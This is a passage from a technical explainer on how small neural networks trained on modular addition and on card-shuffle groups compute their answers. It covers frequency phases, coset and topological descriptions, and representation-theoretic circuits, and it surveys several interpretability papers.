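The integral explains how the neurons of one frequency produce a wave in the sum, but not how different frequencies combine to pick out one answer or how training produces the phases. He et al. study both questions in their network with modulus 23 and 512 ReLU neurons, which they trained on all 529 pairs. Its single-frequency neurons again had doubled phases and together covered all 11 frequencies. Within each frequency, the phases were spread nearly evenly around the circle, and the waves were similar in size across all neurons.

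He and colleagues then replaced ReLU in the trained network with other functions, without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |x|, x², x⁴ and several others, but fell to 4.1% with x and 3.6% with x³, about the same as random guessing. The functions that worked all have a part that has the same value at x and −x. In ReLU, that part is |x|/2, and the remaining part, x/2, cancels across neurons when the phases are evenly spread. This gave them a reason to analyse neurons that square their input, for which the algebra is exact.

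For inputs a and b, a squaring neuron with phase φ contributes to the score of answer c in proportion to

cos²(w(a − b)/2) · [cos w(a + b − c) + 2 cos(wc + 2φ) + cos(w(a + b + c) + 4φ)].

The first term in the bracket is the clock score, which is the same for every neuron of that frequency. The other two terms are errors that depend on the neuron's phase. The larger error is twice as high as the clock score, so a single neuron's output is not a reliable indication of the answer. When the neurons' phases are evenly spread, their positive and negative errors add up to zero. Three neurons of equal strength with phases of 0°, 60° and 120° are enough to cancel both error terms exactly.

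He and colleagues call this a majority vote, although the network adds up scores rather than counting votes. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* gives a rough idea of how many neurons the method needs when the phases are random. Its hand-built ReLU networks for modulus 97, with cosine weights, got 4% of answers right with 16 neurons, 75% with 128 and 99.99% with 512. In these networks, one neuron adds 0.14 on average to the right answer's score, with a standard deviation of 0.48. The average total grows in proportion to the number of neurons, but its standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number, so adding neurons makes the right answer easier to distinguish from the noise.

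### Combining frequencies: an example modulo 7

Even without errors, one frequency separates the right answer from its neighbours only slightly. Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, which is 2. There are three frequencies, and the clock score for answer c at frequency k is the cosine of 2πk(5 + 4 − c)/7. Adding the scores for one, two and three frequencies gives:

| Answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
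| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequencies 1 and 2 | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |
| Frequencies 1, 2 and 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores 1 and the runners-up score 0.62. With two, the scores are 2 and 0.40. With all three, the right answer scores 3 and every other answer scores −0.5. Every wave peaks at the right answer, while the waves partly cancel at any other answer. For any odd prime modulus p, a network that uses all (p − 1)/2 frequencies equally gives the right answer a score of (p − 1)/2 and every other answer −0.5.

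The advantage of more frequencies grows with the modulus. With modulus 113 and a single frequency, the gap between the right answer and the nearest wrong one is only about 0.0015.

The squaring network does not quite match the last row of the table, because it has a distance factor too. Multiplying the clock score by that factor splits each wave into three: half a wave that peaks at a + b, a quarter that peaks at 2a and a quarter that peaks at 2b. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the false peaks are at 3 (from 5 + 5) and 1 (from 4 + 4). With all three frequencies, the right answer scores 1.25, the answers 3 and 1 score 0.375, and the rest score −0.5. The right answer still scores highest, and He and colleagues proved that this holds for every pair once the neurons are fully balanced. The false peaks give a second way to understand the companion circles, which lower the scores around 2a and 2b.

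To test how much the balance matters, He and colleagues built networks with 128 neurons and weights of fixed size. They measured the loss, the error that training tries to reduce. The loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.03 with four, and below 10⁻¹⁴ with all 11. Restricting the phases to a fifth of the circle raised it to 4.82, even with every frequency present. For a fixed number of neurons, spreading them over all frequencies and phases gave the most confident right answers. A network doesn't need every frequency to be right, though, since Yip and colleagues' networks mostly used three to five and were still always right.

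### How one frequency wins in each neuron

Random starting weights contain a little of every frequency. He and colleagues worked out how each frequency in a neuron grows early in training, when all the weights are small. They track three quantities: α, the size of the wave in the input weights; β, its size in the output weights; and the misalignment M, which is twice the input phase minus the output phase. For neurons that square their input, the rates of change are approximately:

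- for α: 2p · αβ · cos M
- for β: p · α² · cos M
- for M: −p · (4β + α²/β) · sin M

Both waves grow quickly when M is near zero, because cos M is near 1, but they shrink at first when M is more than 90°, because cos M is negative. In the third equation, the phases turn towards each other until M reaches zero, where the doubled-phase rule holds. The phases align faster when the waves are larger, and this alignment in turn speeds up the waves' growth.

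The equations for each frequency don't involve the others, so the frequencies grow independently and the one that grows fastest wins. Growth speeds up with size, so a small lead is enough. Suppose two frequencies are both perfectly aligned, with α and β in the ratio that the equations maintain, and one starts 10% larger. By the time it has grown a hundredfold, the other has grown only tenfold. He et al. call the starting sizes and misalignment of each frequency its lottery ticket, and proved that if all frequencies start at the same size, the one with the smallest misalignment wins.

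Each neuron starts from different random weights, so different frequencies come to dominate in different neurons. With enough neurons, every frequency dominates in at least one, and the phases stay spread around the circle as they were at the start. The balance that cancels the errors therefore arises without coordination between neurons. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports that each neuron also concentrates on one frequency in a generalised form of modular addition, where the output phase is the sum of two separate input phases.

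He and colleagues also followed a network trained on only 75% of the pairs. By the end of its memorisation stage, each neuron had a leading frequency, but remnants of other frequencies helped the network fit the training examples. The network correctly answered a held-out pair such as 4 + 5 if 5 + 4 was in the training set, but it failed on pairs missing from the training set in both orders. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights during training, then removed the remnants, and the network began to answer those pairs correctly too.

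The equations fit ReLU networks less exactly than squaring networks. A ReLU neuron that starts with one frequency develops small amounts of other frequencies, mainly multiples of the first. Training with squaring neurons was often unstable because a few fast-growing neurons dominated the output. The proofs also cover only the early part of training.

Wang and colleagues raise a different objection. They say the analysis by He and colleagues starts by writing the weights as waves, so it explains which wave comes to dominate but assumes that waves are the right thing to track.

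## Choosing the level at which to describe the algorithm

Zhong and colleagues counted the clock and the pizza as two algorithms for modular addition. Two later papers, which share several authors, count only one in the same kinds of networks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, by Gavin McCracken and colleagues, describes the networks with number theory. *On the geometry and topology of representations*, by Gabriela Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, uses topology, the study of properties that a shape keeps when stretched or bent. The disagreement is partly about what the networks do and partly about how much two networks can differ and still count as using the same algorithm.

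### When two programs count as one algorithm

Computer scientists have the same difficulty with ordinary programs. *When are two algorithms the same?* (Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008) discusses two versions of Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others. Given 30 and 12, one version divides 30 by 12, which leaves 6, then divides 12 by 6, which leaves 0, so the answer is 6. The other version subtracts the smaller number from the larger until the two are equal, so 30 and 12 become 18 and 12, then 6 and 12, then 6 and 6. People can reasonably disagree about whether these are the same algorithm. On a very simple machine that stores 30 as thirty marks, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so the difference disappears. Blass and colleagues conclude that no precise rule captures what people mean by "the same algorithm".

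*Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* describes two extreme rules for deciding when programs are the same algorithm. Under one, every program is its own algorithm, so someone interpreting a network would need a new reading for each set of random starting weights. Under the other, programs with the same outputs are the same algorithm, so a memorised table would count as the same algorithm as a clock. *On algorithmic equivalence of instruction sequences for computing bit string functions* (2014) looks instead for a family of rules, each of which captures sameness to some degree. Sun and Toneva take a similar view of neural networks, and speak of shared "interpretations" rather than shared algorithms because a definition of sameness that ignores the level of detail gives absurd results.

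### The Chinese Remainder Theorem

The number-theory description starts from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us split one modular sum into sums with smaller moduli. To find 7 + 11 modulo 15, we can work modulo 3 and modulo 5, because 3 × 5 = 15 and 3 and 5 have no common divisor greater than 1.

1. Modulo 3, the number 7 leaves 1 and 11 leaves 2. These add up to 3, which leaves 0, so the answer must be 0, 3, 6, 9 or 12.
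2. Modulo 5, the number 7 leaves 2 and 11 leaves 1. These add up to 3, so the answer must be 3, 8 or 13.
3. Only 3 is on both lists.

Each list is a coset, which here means a set of numbers with the same remainder. The theorem guarantees that any coset modulo 3 and any coset modulo 5 share exactly one number from 0 to 14.

A network can also find that number by adding waves, without making lists. Modulo 15, a cosine of frequency 5 repeats every three numbers, so it peaks on a whole coset, and a cosine of frequency 3 repeats every five. Suppose a network adds one wave of each frequency, both peaking at the right answer, 3. Because 3 is in both cosets, it gets the highest total, 1 + 1 = 2. The numbers 9 and 12 score 1 on the first wave but only 0.31 on the second, while 8 and 13 score −0.5 on the first and 1 on the second.

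### Approximate cosets

McCracken and colleagues expected networks to use the theorem when the modulus has suitable factors. Networks did favour frequencies that divide the modulus, but they often learned only one such frequency, along with others that do not divide it. Neurons behaved alike whether or not their frequency divided the modulus, which led the researchers to loosen the definition of a coset.

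Their example compares frequency 11 for the moduli 66 and 67. Modulo 66, the wave repeats exactly every six numbers. It has height 1 at the 11 multiples of 6 from 0 to 60, which form an exact coset. A ReLU neuron that receives this wave outputs 1 at these multiples, 0.5 at the numbers next to them, and 0 at the rest.

Modulo 67, one cycle takes about 6.09 numbers, so the wave slowly drifts out of step with the multiples of 6. Its height is 1 at 0, 0.996 at 6, 0.98 at 12 and 0.89 at 30. The wave repeats exactly within the range only if its frequency shares a factor with the modulus. No frequency does when the modulus is prime, so every coset is approximate.

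An approximate coset is a set of the form {c − k₁d, …, c − d, c, c + d, …, c + k₂d}. It contains a central number c and the numbers within k₁ steps of size d in one direction and k₂ steps in the other. The step d is the one that moves the wave least. When the frequency f shares no factor with the modulus, d is the number for which f × d leaves remainder 1. For frequency 11 modulo 67, d is 61, because 11 × 61 = 671 = 10 × 67 + 1. Stepping forwards by 61 is the same as stepping backwards by 6. The neuron responds to the 33 numbers within 16 steps of the peak.

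This definition is very broad because it covers the positive half of any wave of a single frequency. McCracken and colleagues prove that wave-shaped neurons in the first layer respond only on approximate cosets, and they acknowledge that every sinusoid satisfies the theorem. If we already know that the neurons are waves, the theorem mostly supplies a new name. The number-theory description therefore needs support from predictions that don't follow from the waves alone. One such prediction is that networks should be biased toward exact cosets where these exist. In an experiment with 5,000 networks trained modulo 66, every design showed this bias.

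### Why about log n frequencies are enough

The Chinese Remainder Theorem needs few smaller sums, because a number n has at most log₂ n prime factors. McCracken and colleagues argue that networks need a similarly small number of frequencies, even for a prime modulus. They model the score of each answer as a sum of m cosines with random frequencies, all peaking at the right answer. A wrong answer can come close to the top score only if it lies near a peak of almost every wave. A simplified version of the argument for modulus 113 goes as follows:

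1. Call an answer near a wave's peak if the wave's height there is above 0.5. This holds for about a third of the cycle.
2. Because 113 is prime, a random frequency is equally likely to put a given wrong answer at any point of the cycle except the peak itself. The answer is near the peak with a probability of about 1/3.
3. For m frequencies chosen independently, it is near all m peaks with a probability of about (1/3)ᵐ.
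4. There are 112 wrong answers, so on average about 112/3ᵐ of them are near every peak. That is about 37 for one frequency, 4 for three and 0.5 for five.
5. A modulus three times as large has about three times as many wrong answers, and one extra frequency cancels the increase. The number of frequencies therefore only has to grow in proportion to log n.

Any wrong answer that is not near every peak scores at least 0.5 less than the right one. The theorem in the paper asks for a lead that grows with the number of frequencies. It states that the right answer leads every other answer by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, if

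m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

With δ ≈ 0.156 and ρ = 1/2, this becomes m > ln n. For modulus 113, ln n is 4.7, and Nanda and colleagues found five key frequencies in their main network. The match at one modulus is weak evidence, because δ and ρ are free choices. The proof is also partly heuristic, because it replaces each cosine with a parabola, which is a poor approximation far from the peak.

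A better test is how the number of frequencies grows with the modulus. McCracken and colleagues trained plain layered networks at moduli from 3 to 4,999, and transformers with constant or ordinary attention at moduli from 7 to 4,013. The moduli included primes, powers of 2 and numbers with many factors. Logarithmic curves fitted the frequency counts very closely in all three designs. But the training settings changed along with the modulus. In the layered networks, weight decay fell from 0.005 at the smallest modulus to 0.0000005 at the largest, so the modulus may not be the only cause of the growth.

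They also trained networks with one to four layers under many combinations of learning rate and weight decay, with ten random starts for each. Replacing the neurons' inputs with fitted waves left accuracy at 100% in a large share of these settings. In the later layers of transformers, the fit needed waves in a + b as well as in a and b.

The theorem gives a sufficient number of frequencies, but training may produce a different number. The network studied by He and colleagues, with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs, used every available frequency. Adding a second hidden layer or trainable embeddings to such a network reduces the count to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why.

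How a network is trained also affects how many frequencies it uses. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks on arithmetic modulo 31, where 15 frequencies are available. After ordinary training, a network that kept only its eight strongest frequencies was still right 97% of the time. When every neuron in the first layer received a learning signal of equal size during training, accuracy with eight frequencies was 86%, because the network relied on more frequencies.

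### Discs and tori

The topological description starts with the totals that enter the neurons, before ReLU. Each pair of inputs produces one total for every neuron of a given frequency, and we can treat this list of totals as a point with one coordinate per neuron. There are 3,481 pairs modulo 59, and their points form a shape.

Each neuron's total is a wave in a plus a wave in b. Let θ be the angle of a on its circle and η the angle of b. If the neurons' phases for the two inputs are unrelated, the shape needs the four coordinates (cos θ, sin θ, cos η, sin η). The first two trace a circle as a changes, and the other two trace a circle as b changes. Pairing every point on one circle with every point on the other gives the doughnut-shaped torus.

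If each neuron has the same phase for both inputs, only the two coordinates (cos θ + cos η, sin θ + sin η) matter. These points fill a disc, and each is twice the corresponding midpoint in the pizza algorithm.

The disc is a projection of the torus, obtained by adding the first coordinate to the third and the second to the fourth. On an ordinary clock, the pair 1 and 7 is the torus point (0.87, 0.5, −0.87, −0.5), and the pair 2 and 8 is (0.5, 0.87, −0.5, −0.87). Both land on (0, 0) in the disc, so the network can no longer distinguish the two pairs at that frequency.

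A network that keeps the whole torus doesn't have this problem. Wang and colleagues prove that a ReLU network whose input phases are unrelated, and whose answer phases equal their sum, becomes almost certain to add correctly as its width grows. Averaged over the phases, an answer's score depends only on its distance from a + b, as in the clock formula.

Betti numbers let a computer tell these shapes apart by counting their holes:

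| Shape | Separate pieces | Loops | Enclosed hollows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Circle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Torus | 1 | 2 | 1 |

One of the torus's loops goes around the doughnut's central hole, and the other goes around the tube. The hollow is the space inside the tube. Software estimates these numbers from separate points by joining points within a certain distance of each other, gradually increasing that distance, and recording which holes persist.

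Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared four network designs on arithmetic modulo 59. One adds the two embeddings before the neurons, one places them side by side, and the other two are transformers with constant and ordinary attention. Only the side-by-side design needed four principal components, each explaining an equal share of the variance, as expected for a torus, where the cosine and sine of each input vary equally. The other three needed two. Betti numbers from 100 random starts per design were consistent with this, indicating mostly discs in those three designs and tori in the side-by-side networks.

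The disc was unexpected for ordinary attention. In the textbook clock, attention has already multiplied the coordinates, so the totals entering the neurons should form a circle with one point for each sum. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a disc even in the saved network that Zhong and colleagues had published as their example of a clock, and they conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. However, a few neurons did receive a wave in a + b, so attention does a little of the multiplying that the clock requires.

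### Two algorithms or one

Zhong and colleagues used "algorithm" for what a network does with one circle of numbers. The clock algorithm has to multiply, while the pizza algorithm needs only absolute values. This affects how the score of an answer responds to small changes in the two embeddings. If a network starts by adding the embeddings, the score responds to both in the same way, which is generally not true of a clock. The similarity between the two responses was 99% in their example network with constant attention and 33% in the one with ordinary attention. When they kept only one circle, the constant-attention network's accuracy fell to zero at certain distances between the inputs, while the ordinary-attention network's accuracy did not depend on distance. They defined the pizza by this pattern in its outputs, not by a particular circuit, and they expected some networks to be mixtures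 of the two algorithms.

McCracken and colleagues use "algorithm" to mean a strategy of the whole network. They call the one they found the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The network uses about log n frequencies. Neurons of each frequency pick out approximate cosets that contain the answer, and the network adds the results so that the number common to all the cosets scores highest. On this view, clock and pizza are two ways to carry out one step of the algorithm. The paper compares them to versions of a search program that store their pending items in different data structures.

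Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues call their networks the same in a different sense. All the networks turn a torus into a circle of answers, and some map it to a disc first. The disc and the torus have different Betti numbers, so the networks count as the same only if we also treat a space and its projection as the same. But a circle that records a and ignores b is also a projection of the torus, and no network could use it to add a and b. Their argument therefore depends on the formulas for where the networks map each pair of inputs, as well as on the shapes.

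The two kinds of attention are similar by these measurements, but not identical. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared the input pairs to which neurons respond most strongly. By their measure, the gap between the two attention designs was about an eighth of the gap between adding the embeddings and placing them side by side. For responses to small changes in the embeddings, the first gap was more than half the second. The designs differ on average, but individual networks overlap, so neither of Zhong and colleagues' measures always identifies the design.

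A clock-like pattern of scores also doesn't prove that a network uses the clock algorithm. In Sager and colleagues' networks, which receive the two inputs separately and have no attention, the right answer's score hardly depends on the distance between the inputs. These networks scored between 0.976 and 0.990 on the measure that gave 0.17 for the pizza example and 0.85 for the clock example. This rules out the pizza formula, but a torus followed by ReLU would give the same result as a clock. The share of variance explained is also a poor test, because each formula explains 81% of the variance in ideal scores generated from the other.

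So there is good evidence that the textbook clock does not correctly describe what enters the neurons in these transformers. The remaining differences are real, but whether they make two separate algorithms depends on the level of description.

### What each level predicts and hides

| Level | What it predicts | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Trigonometry | The score of each answer, and which pairs fail when a frequency is missing | What networks with different frequencies have in common |
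| Number theory | How the number of frequencies grows with the modulus, and a preference for exact cosets | How neurons combine the inputs, and which pairs are hardest |
| Topology | Whether the totals entering the neurons keep different pairs apart | Which number lies where, and how large the errors are |

Betti numbers, which count features such as connected pieces and loops, leave out the most detail. If the numbers around a circle were shuffled, the circle would still have one piece and one loop, but a network could no longer add by rotating it.

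Even the trigonometric description leaves out properties that matter in use. Sager and colleagues distinguish the algorithm from the circuit, their term for how the work is spread over neurons. Every learning rule that led to generalisation produced the same wave method, but the spread of work varied widely. Of the 256 neurons in the first layer, the network effectively used about 123 with a training method called Lion, and about 254 when the researchers equalised the neurons' learning signals. Networks that spread the work more evenly were more robust to random deletion of neurons, while more concentrated ones learned subtraction about twice as fast afterwards. The waves accounted for only 57% of the variance in the logits after ordinary training, although a formula fitted from them classified every held-out pair correctly.

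Comparing networks without naming an algorithm still requires choosing a level of description. Sun and Toneva make variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect the task, then check whether the internal states of one network can be turned into those of another by multiplying and adding. They tried this on language models that complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". The average score was 0.13 between two families of models, but 0.73 and 0.92 within them. Multiplying and adding can turn a torus into a disc but can't turn the disc back into a torus, so we expect this method to separate two kinds of network that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues group together.

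An interpreter should therefore choose the level that suits the prediction they need to make. To work out which sums a damaged network will get wrong, they need the phases and the distance between the inputs. To estimate how many frequencies a network will use at a much larger modulus, they can ignore the difference between the clock and pizza algorithms. At any level, it also helps to check which networks the description rules out. A description based on approximate cosets is compatible with every single-frequency wave, whereas one that places a disc at the input to the neurons rules out the textbook clock.

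## Reading operations in which order matters

The algorithms described so far all add numbers on a clock, where 9 + 5 and 5 + 9 give the same answer. But doing two card shuffles in the opposite order usually gives a different stack. A single wave assigns one number to each element of a group (a complex number, if we keep the cosine and sine together), and combining two elements multiplies their numbers. The product is the same in either order, so a wave assigns both stacks the same number. Matrices can represent the difference, because the product of two matrices generally depends on their order.

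### The six shuffles of three cards

We can name each shuffle after the stack it makes from A, B, C. BAC swaps the top two cards, and BCA moves the top card to the bottom. To write the shuffles as matrices, we place the three positions in the stack at the corners of an equilateral triangle, with the top at (1, 0), the middle at (−0.5, 0.87) and the bottom at (−0.5, −0.87), where 0.87 is √3/2 rounded. A single 2 × 2 matrix then describes how a shuffle moves all three cards between corners. BAC exchanges the top and middle corners, so its matrix is a reflection. BCA sends top to bottom, middle to top and bottom to middle, so its matrix is a rotation by 120°.

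| Shuffle | First row | Second row | Trace | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| BAC | −0.5, 0.87 | 0.87, 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| BCA | −0.5, 0.87 | −0.87, −0.5 | −1 | 1 |
| CAB | −0.5, −0.87 | 0.87, −0.5 | −1 | 1 |
| ACB | 1, 0 | 0, −1 | 0 | −1 |
| CBA | −0.5, −0.87 | −0.87, 0.5 | 0 | −1 |

To multiply two matrices, we pair each row of the left one with each column of the right one, multiply entry by entry and add. The right-hand matrix acts first. Swapping the top two cards and then moving the top card to the bottom is therefore BCA × BAC:

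- top left: (−0.5) × (−0.5) + 0.87 × 0.87 = 1
- top right: (−0.5) × 0.87 + 0.87 × 0.5 = 0
- bottom left: (−0.87) × (−0.5) + (−0.5) × 0.87 = 0
- bottom right: (−0.87) × 0.87 + (−0.5) × 0.5 = −1

This is the matrix of ACB. Multiplying in the opposite order, BAC × BCA, gives the matrix with rows (−0.5, −0.87) and (−0.87, 0.5), which is the matrix of CBA. Both results match what happens when real cards are rearranged.

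Matrices that multiply the way group elements combine form a representation of the group. The 3 × 3 matrices that shuffle three coordinates form another representation. They all leave the vector (1, 1, 1) unchanged, so this representation splits into a one-dimensional part that never moves and the two-dimensional part in the table. The two-dimensional part is an irreducible representation, meaning that it doesn't split further, because no line through the centre of the triangle stays in place under all six shuffles.

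The group has two other irreducible representations, both of size 1. The trivial representation assigns the number 1 to every shuffle. The sign representation assigns 1 to shuffles made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest. The squares of the sizes of a finite group's irreducible representations always add up to the number of elements in the group, and here 1 + 1 + 4 = 6.

The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries. A representation's character is the function that assigns each group element the trace of its matrix. The character doesn't depend on the choice of axes and is largest for the element that changes nothing. For a clock turn through an angle θ, the 2 × 2 rotation matrix has trace 2 cos θ, so the clock score for modular addition is half a character. For the three cards, the trace equals the number of cards that stay in place, minus 1.

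### Multiplying matrices and taking the trace

*A Toy Model of Universality*, by Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda, proposed that networks combine group elements in three steps:

1. Look up the matrices of the two inputs.
2. Multiply them to get the matrix of the combined element.
3. For each possible answer, multiply by the matrix that undoes that answer and take the trace.

If the answer is right, undoing it leaves nothing changed, and the trace is as large as it can be. Swapping the top two cards and then moving the top card to the bottom gives these scores:

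| Answer | ABC | BAC | BCA | CAB | ACB | CBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Sign | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Twice the trace plus the sign | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 5 | −1 |

The sign alone can't distinguish ACB from two wrong answers, but the weighted sum gives every wrong answer the same low score. Adding frequencies has the same effect in modular addition.

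Chughtai and colleagues examined a network with one layer of 128 ReLU neurons that combines the 120 shuffles of five cards. It used two representations, the sign and a "standard" one made of 4 × 4 matrices. The characters of these two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the logits. The embeddings occupied only 17 of the 120 available dimensions, one for the sign and 16 for the entries of a 4 × 4 matrix. Seven neurons were used only for the sign, 119 only for the standard representation, and two never fired.

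Most of the variation in the standard neurons' outputs depended on one input alone, and the entries of the product matrix accounted for only 11.3%. Removing the parts that depended on one input alone made no difference, but removing the part that reflected the product matrix raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing.

They then tested seven groups and two network designs. All the networks fitted the description, but training runs that differed only in their random start often learned different representations, just as they learn different frequencies in modular addition.

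The evidence is weakest at step 2. The researchers recovered the product matrices almost exactly from the neurons' outputs, so the outputs contain the product. They did not work out how neurons that only add and apply ReLU had computed it.

### Sorting shuffles into cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same kind of network on shuffles of five and six cards and came to a different conclusion. They plotted single neurons' totals before ReLU and noticed that each input contributed only a few distinct values. Each value corresponded to one coset, a class of shuffles that share some property.

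If we shuffle three cards twice, whether the top card ends up on the bottom depends on one fact about each shuffle. For the first shuffle, it is where the top card goes, which groups the six possible shuffles into the pairs ABC and ACB, BAC and CAB, and BCA and CBA. For the second, it is which position the bottom card comes from, which gives the pairs ABC and BAC, ACB and CAB, and BCA and CBA. The pairs are cosets in both cases, but the two groupings differ because the order of the shuffles matters. They would be the same for addition on a clock, where order doesn't matter.

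A neuron can compute the answer by assigning the values 1, 0 and −1 to the top, middle and bottom positions. It starts with the value of the position from which the second shuffle takes the bottom card and subtracts the value of the position to which the first shuffle sends the top card. The difference is zero only if the two positions are the same, in which case the top card ends up on the bottom. In our example, the swap sends A to the middle, with value 0, and the second shuffle takes the bottom card from the top, with value 1. The difference is 1, so the neuron fires, and A is not on the bottom.

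ReLU outputs zero for negative totals, so a second neuron with the signs reversed is needed to detect them. When either neuron fires, the output weights favour answers that put the card somewhere other than the position being tested. Testing every card against every position takes nine tests for three cards and 25 for five, and the results together identify the shuffle.

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on five cards and 100 on six. By their measure, over 99.2% of the neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall. Removing the neurons that failed this test left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 five-card networks.

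They also explained why the logits look like traces. The number of cards that the right answer and a candidate answer put in the same place equals the trace plus 1, so a network can produce these logits by counting, without multiplying any matrices. They found no evidence of matrix multiplication except for the sign representation, whose matrices are single numbers.

The results of their causal interventions matched their predictions. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution to the neurons reduced accuracy to 0%, while reversing the signs of both inputs' contributions left it at 100%. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value cut the loss by a factor of several million, which makes sense if the neurons must respond to any nonzero total.

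Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, repeated these interventions on networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, that group has no subgroups that could supply useful cosets. Every intervention nevertheless changed the results in the same direction as before. Reversing one sign again brought accuracy to 0%, and the absolute value again reduced the loss, from 0.071 to 0.0045. The interventions could have refuted the coset reading, but passing them supports it only weakly.

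Wu and colleagues also point out gaps in the coset reading. It doesn't specify which values a network uses. Many choices give zero in the right cases, but some also give totals close to zero in wrong cases, which would cause mistakes. The reading also puts few limits on the output weights, and it doesn't explain why each neuron uses a single representation even though a function that is constant on cosets usually mixes several.

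### Vectors that the matrices permute

To find the missing structure, Wu and colleagues simplified the weights step by step:

1. They wrote each neuron's three sets of weights (for the two inputs and the answers) as three matrices in one representation.
2. By analogy with the phase rule in modular addition, they guessed that the answer matrix was proportional to the product of the input matrices, and confirmed it.
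3. They found that each matrix had rank one, meaning that two vectors determine it. Every entry is a number from one vector times a number from the other.
4. One of these vectors was the same for both inputs and, in many networks, for all neurons that used the representation.
5. The remaining vectors fell into a few tight clusters. When they applied the group's matrices to the cluster centres, the centres only changed places.

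For the 24 shuffles of four cards, the vectors in one network were the corners of a tetrahedron. For the 60 even shuffles of five cards, they formed an icosahedron. The standard representation of all 120 five-card shuffles permutes five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. We built our three-card matrices to permute the corners of a triangle.

Suppose a network performs shuffle y and then shuffle x. Its score for answer z, up to scaling, is

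−Σ (b · ρ(z)b′) × ReLU(b · ρ(x)a − a · ρ(y)b′),

where ρ(x) is the matrix of x, a is the shared vector, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs b, b′ of vectors in the set. Each pair has its own neuron, or several that together act as one. The neuron for b and b′ checks whether the card that starts at b′ ends up at b. Its ReLU part is the coset calculation from above, with a fixing the values of the positions. If a is (1, 0.58), the top, middle and bottom corners get the values 1, 0 and −1.

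For our two shuffles, three of the nine neurons fire. The neurons for "A on the bottom" and "C on top" output 1, and the neuron for "C on the bottom" outputs 2. Each neuron subtracts its output from the score of every answer that has its placement, and adds half its output to the score of every other answer. ACB has none of the three placements, so it scores half of 1 + 1 + 2, which is 2. BCA and CAB score 0.5, and the other three answers score −1.

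This method works for any two shuffles of three cards. A neuron never fires for a placement that occurs in the right answer, so the right answer loses no points. For a wrong answer, the totals entering the neurons for its three placements add up to zero but aren't all zero, so at least one is positive. The neuron with that total fires and lowers the answer's score. The three positions must have different values, because otherwise a wrong answer could tie with the right one.

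The trace reading predicts scores of 0, −1, 0, 0, 2 and −1, while this circuit gives −1, −1, 0.5, 0.5, 2 and −1. The predicted scores still account for 80% of the variance in the circuit's scores. As with the clock and pizza formulas, a good fit doesn't show which computation a network uses.

The vector sets also help explain a puzzling result in *A Toy Model of Universality*. Five-card networks learned the standard representation more often than its product with the sign, which has the same dimension. The smallest vector set for the standard representation has five members, so a full circuit needs 5 × 5 = 25 neurons. The smallest set for the product has ten members, so a full circuit needs 100. The six-dimensional representation needs 20 vectors and 400 neurons, and it never appeared in 50 training runs.

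Size isn't a strict limit, though. A full circuit for one of the five-dimensional representations needs 144 neurons, and the main network of Chughtai and colleagues has only 128, but training sometimes produced that representation.

For single neurons, the new reading combines the two older ones. Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's weights for one input have the vector-set form exactly when they use a single irreducible representation and are constant on cosets. Each older reading had described one of these two properties, but neither described how neurons work together, including the shared vector and the complete set of pairs.

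This fuller description held for only 55 of 100 networks trained on five-card shuffles, 52 of 100 on four-card shuffles and 22 of 100 on the even five-card shuffles. In the rest, the shared vector varied between neurons or some pairs were missing. The researchers found these exceptions when they tried and failed to prove the networks' accuracy from the reading. Five-card networks whose shared vector varied tended to have higher losses and larger weights, which suggests that training had stopped at a poorer solution. In every five-card network that did fit, replacing all the weights with idealised ones lowered the loss.

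### A theorem about single neurons

In June 2026, the researchers who had studied single-frequency neurons modulo 23 extended their analysis to every finite group. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, by Jianliang He and colleagues, uses the group version of the Fourier transform. For weights u(g) on a group with |G| elements, it gives one matrix per irreducible representation:

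û[ρ] = (1/|G|) Σ u(g) ρ(g⁻¹).

For clock arithmetic, each of these matrices is a single complex number. For the 120 shuffles of five cards, the matrices have 1 + 1 + 16 + 16 + 25 + 25 + 36 = 120 entries in total, so the transform again loses no information.

The theorem says that each neuron ends up with a single irreducible representation, other than the trivial one, together with its complex conjugate where that is different. The neuron's three matrices for that representation have rank one, and the answer matrix is a positive multiple of the product of the two input matrices. For single complex numbers, this last condition is the familiar rule that the answer phase is the sum of the input phases. The result holds with probability one over the random starting weights, under these assumptions:

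- The network has one layer of neurons, and they square their input.
- Training uses every pair of elements, so there are no new cases to generalise to.
- The logits start close to zero, and the proof uses an approximation to the loss that is accurate only while they stay small.
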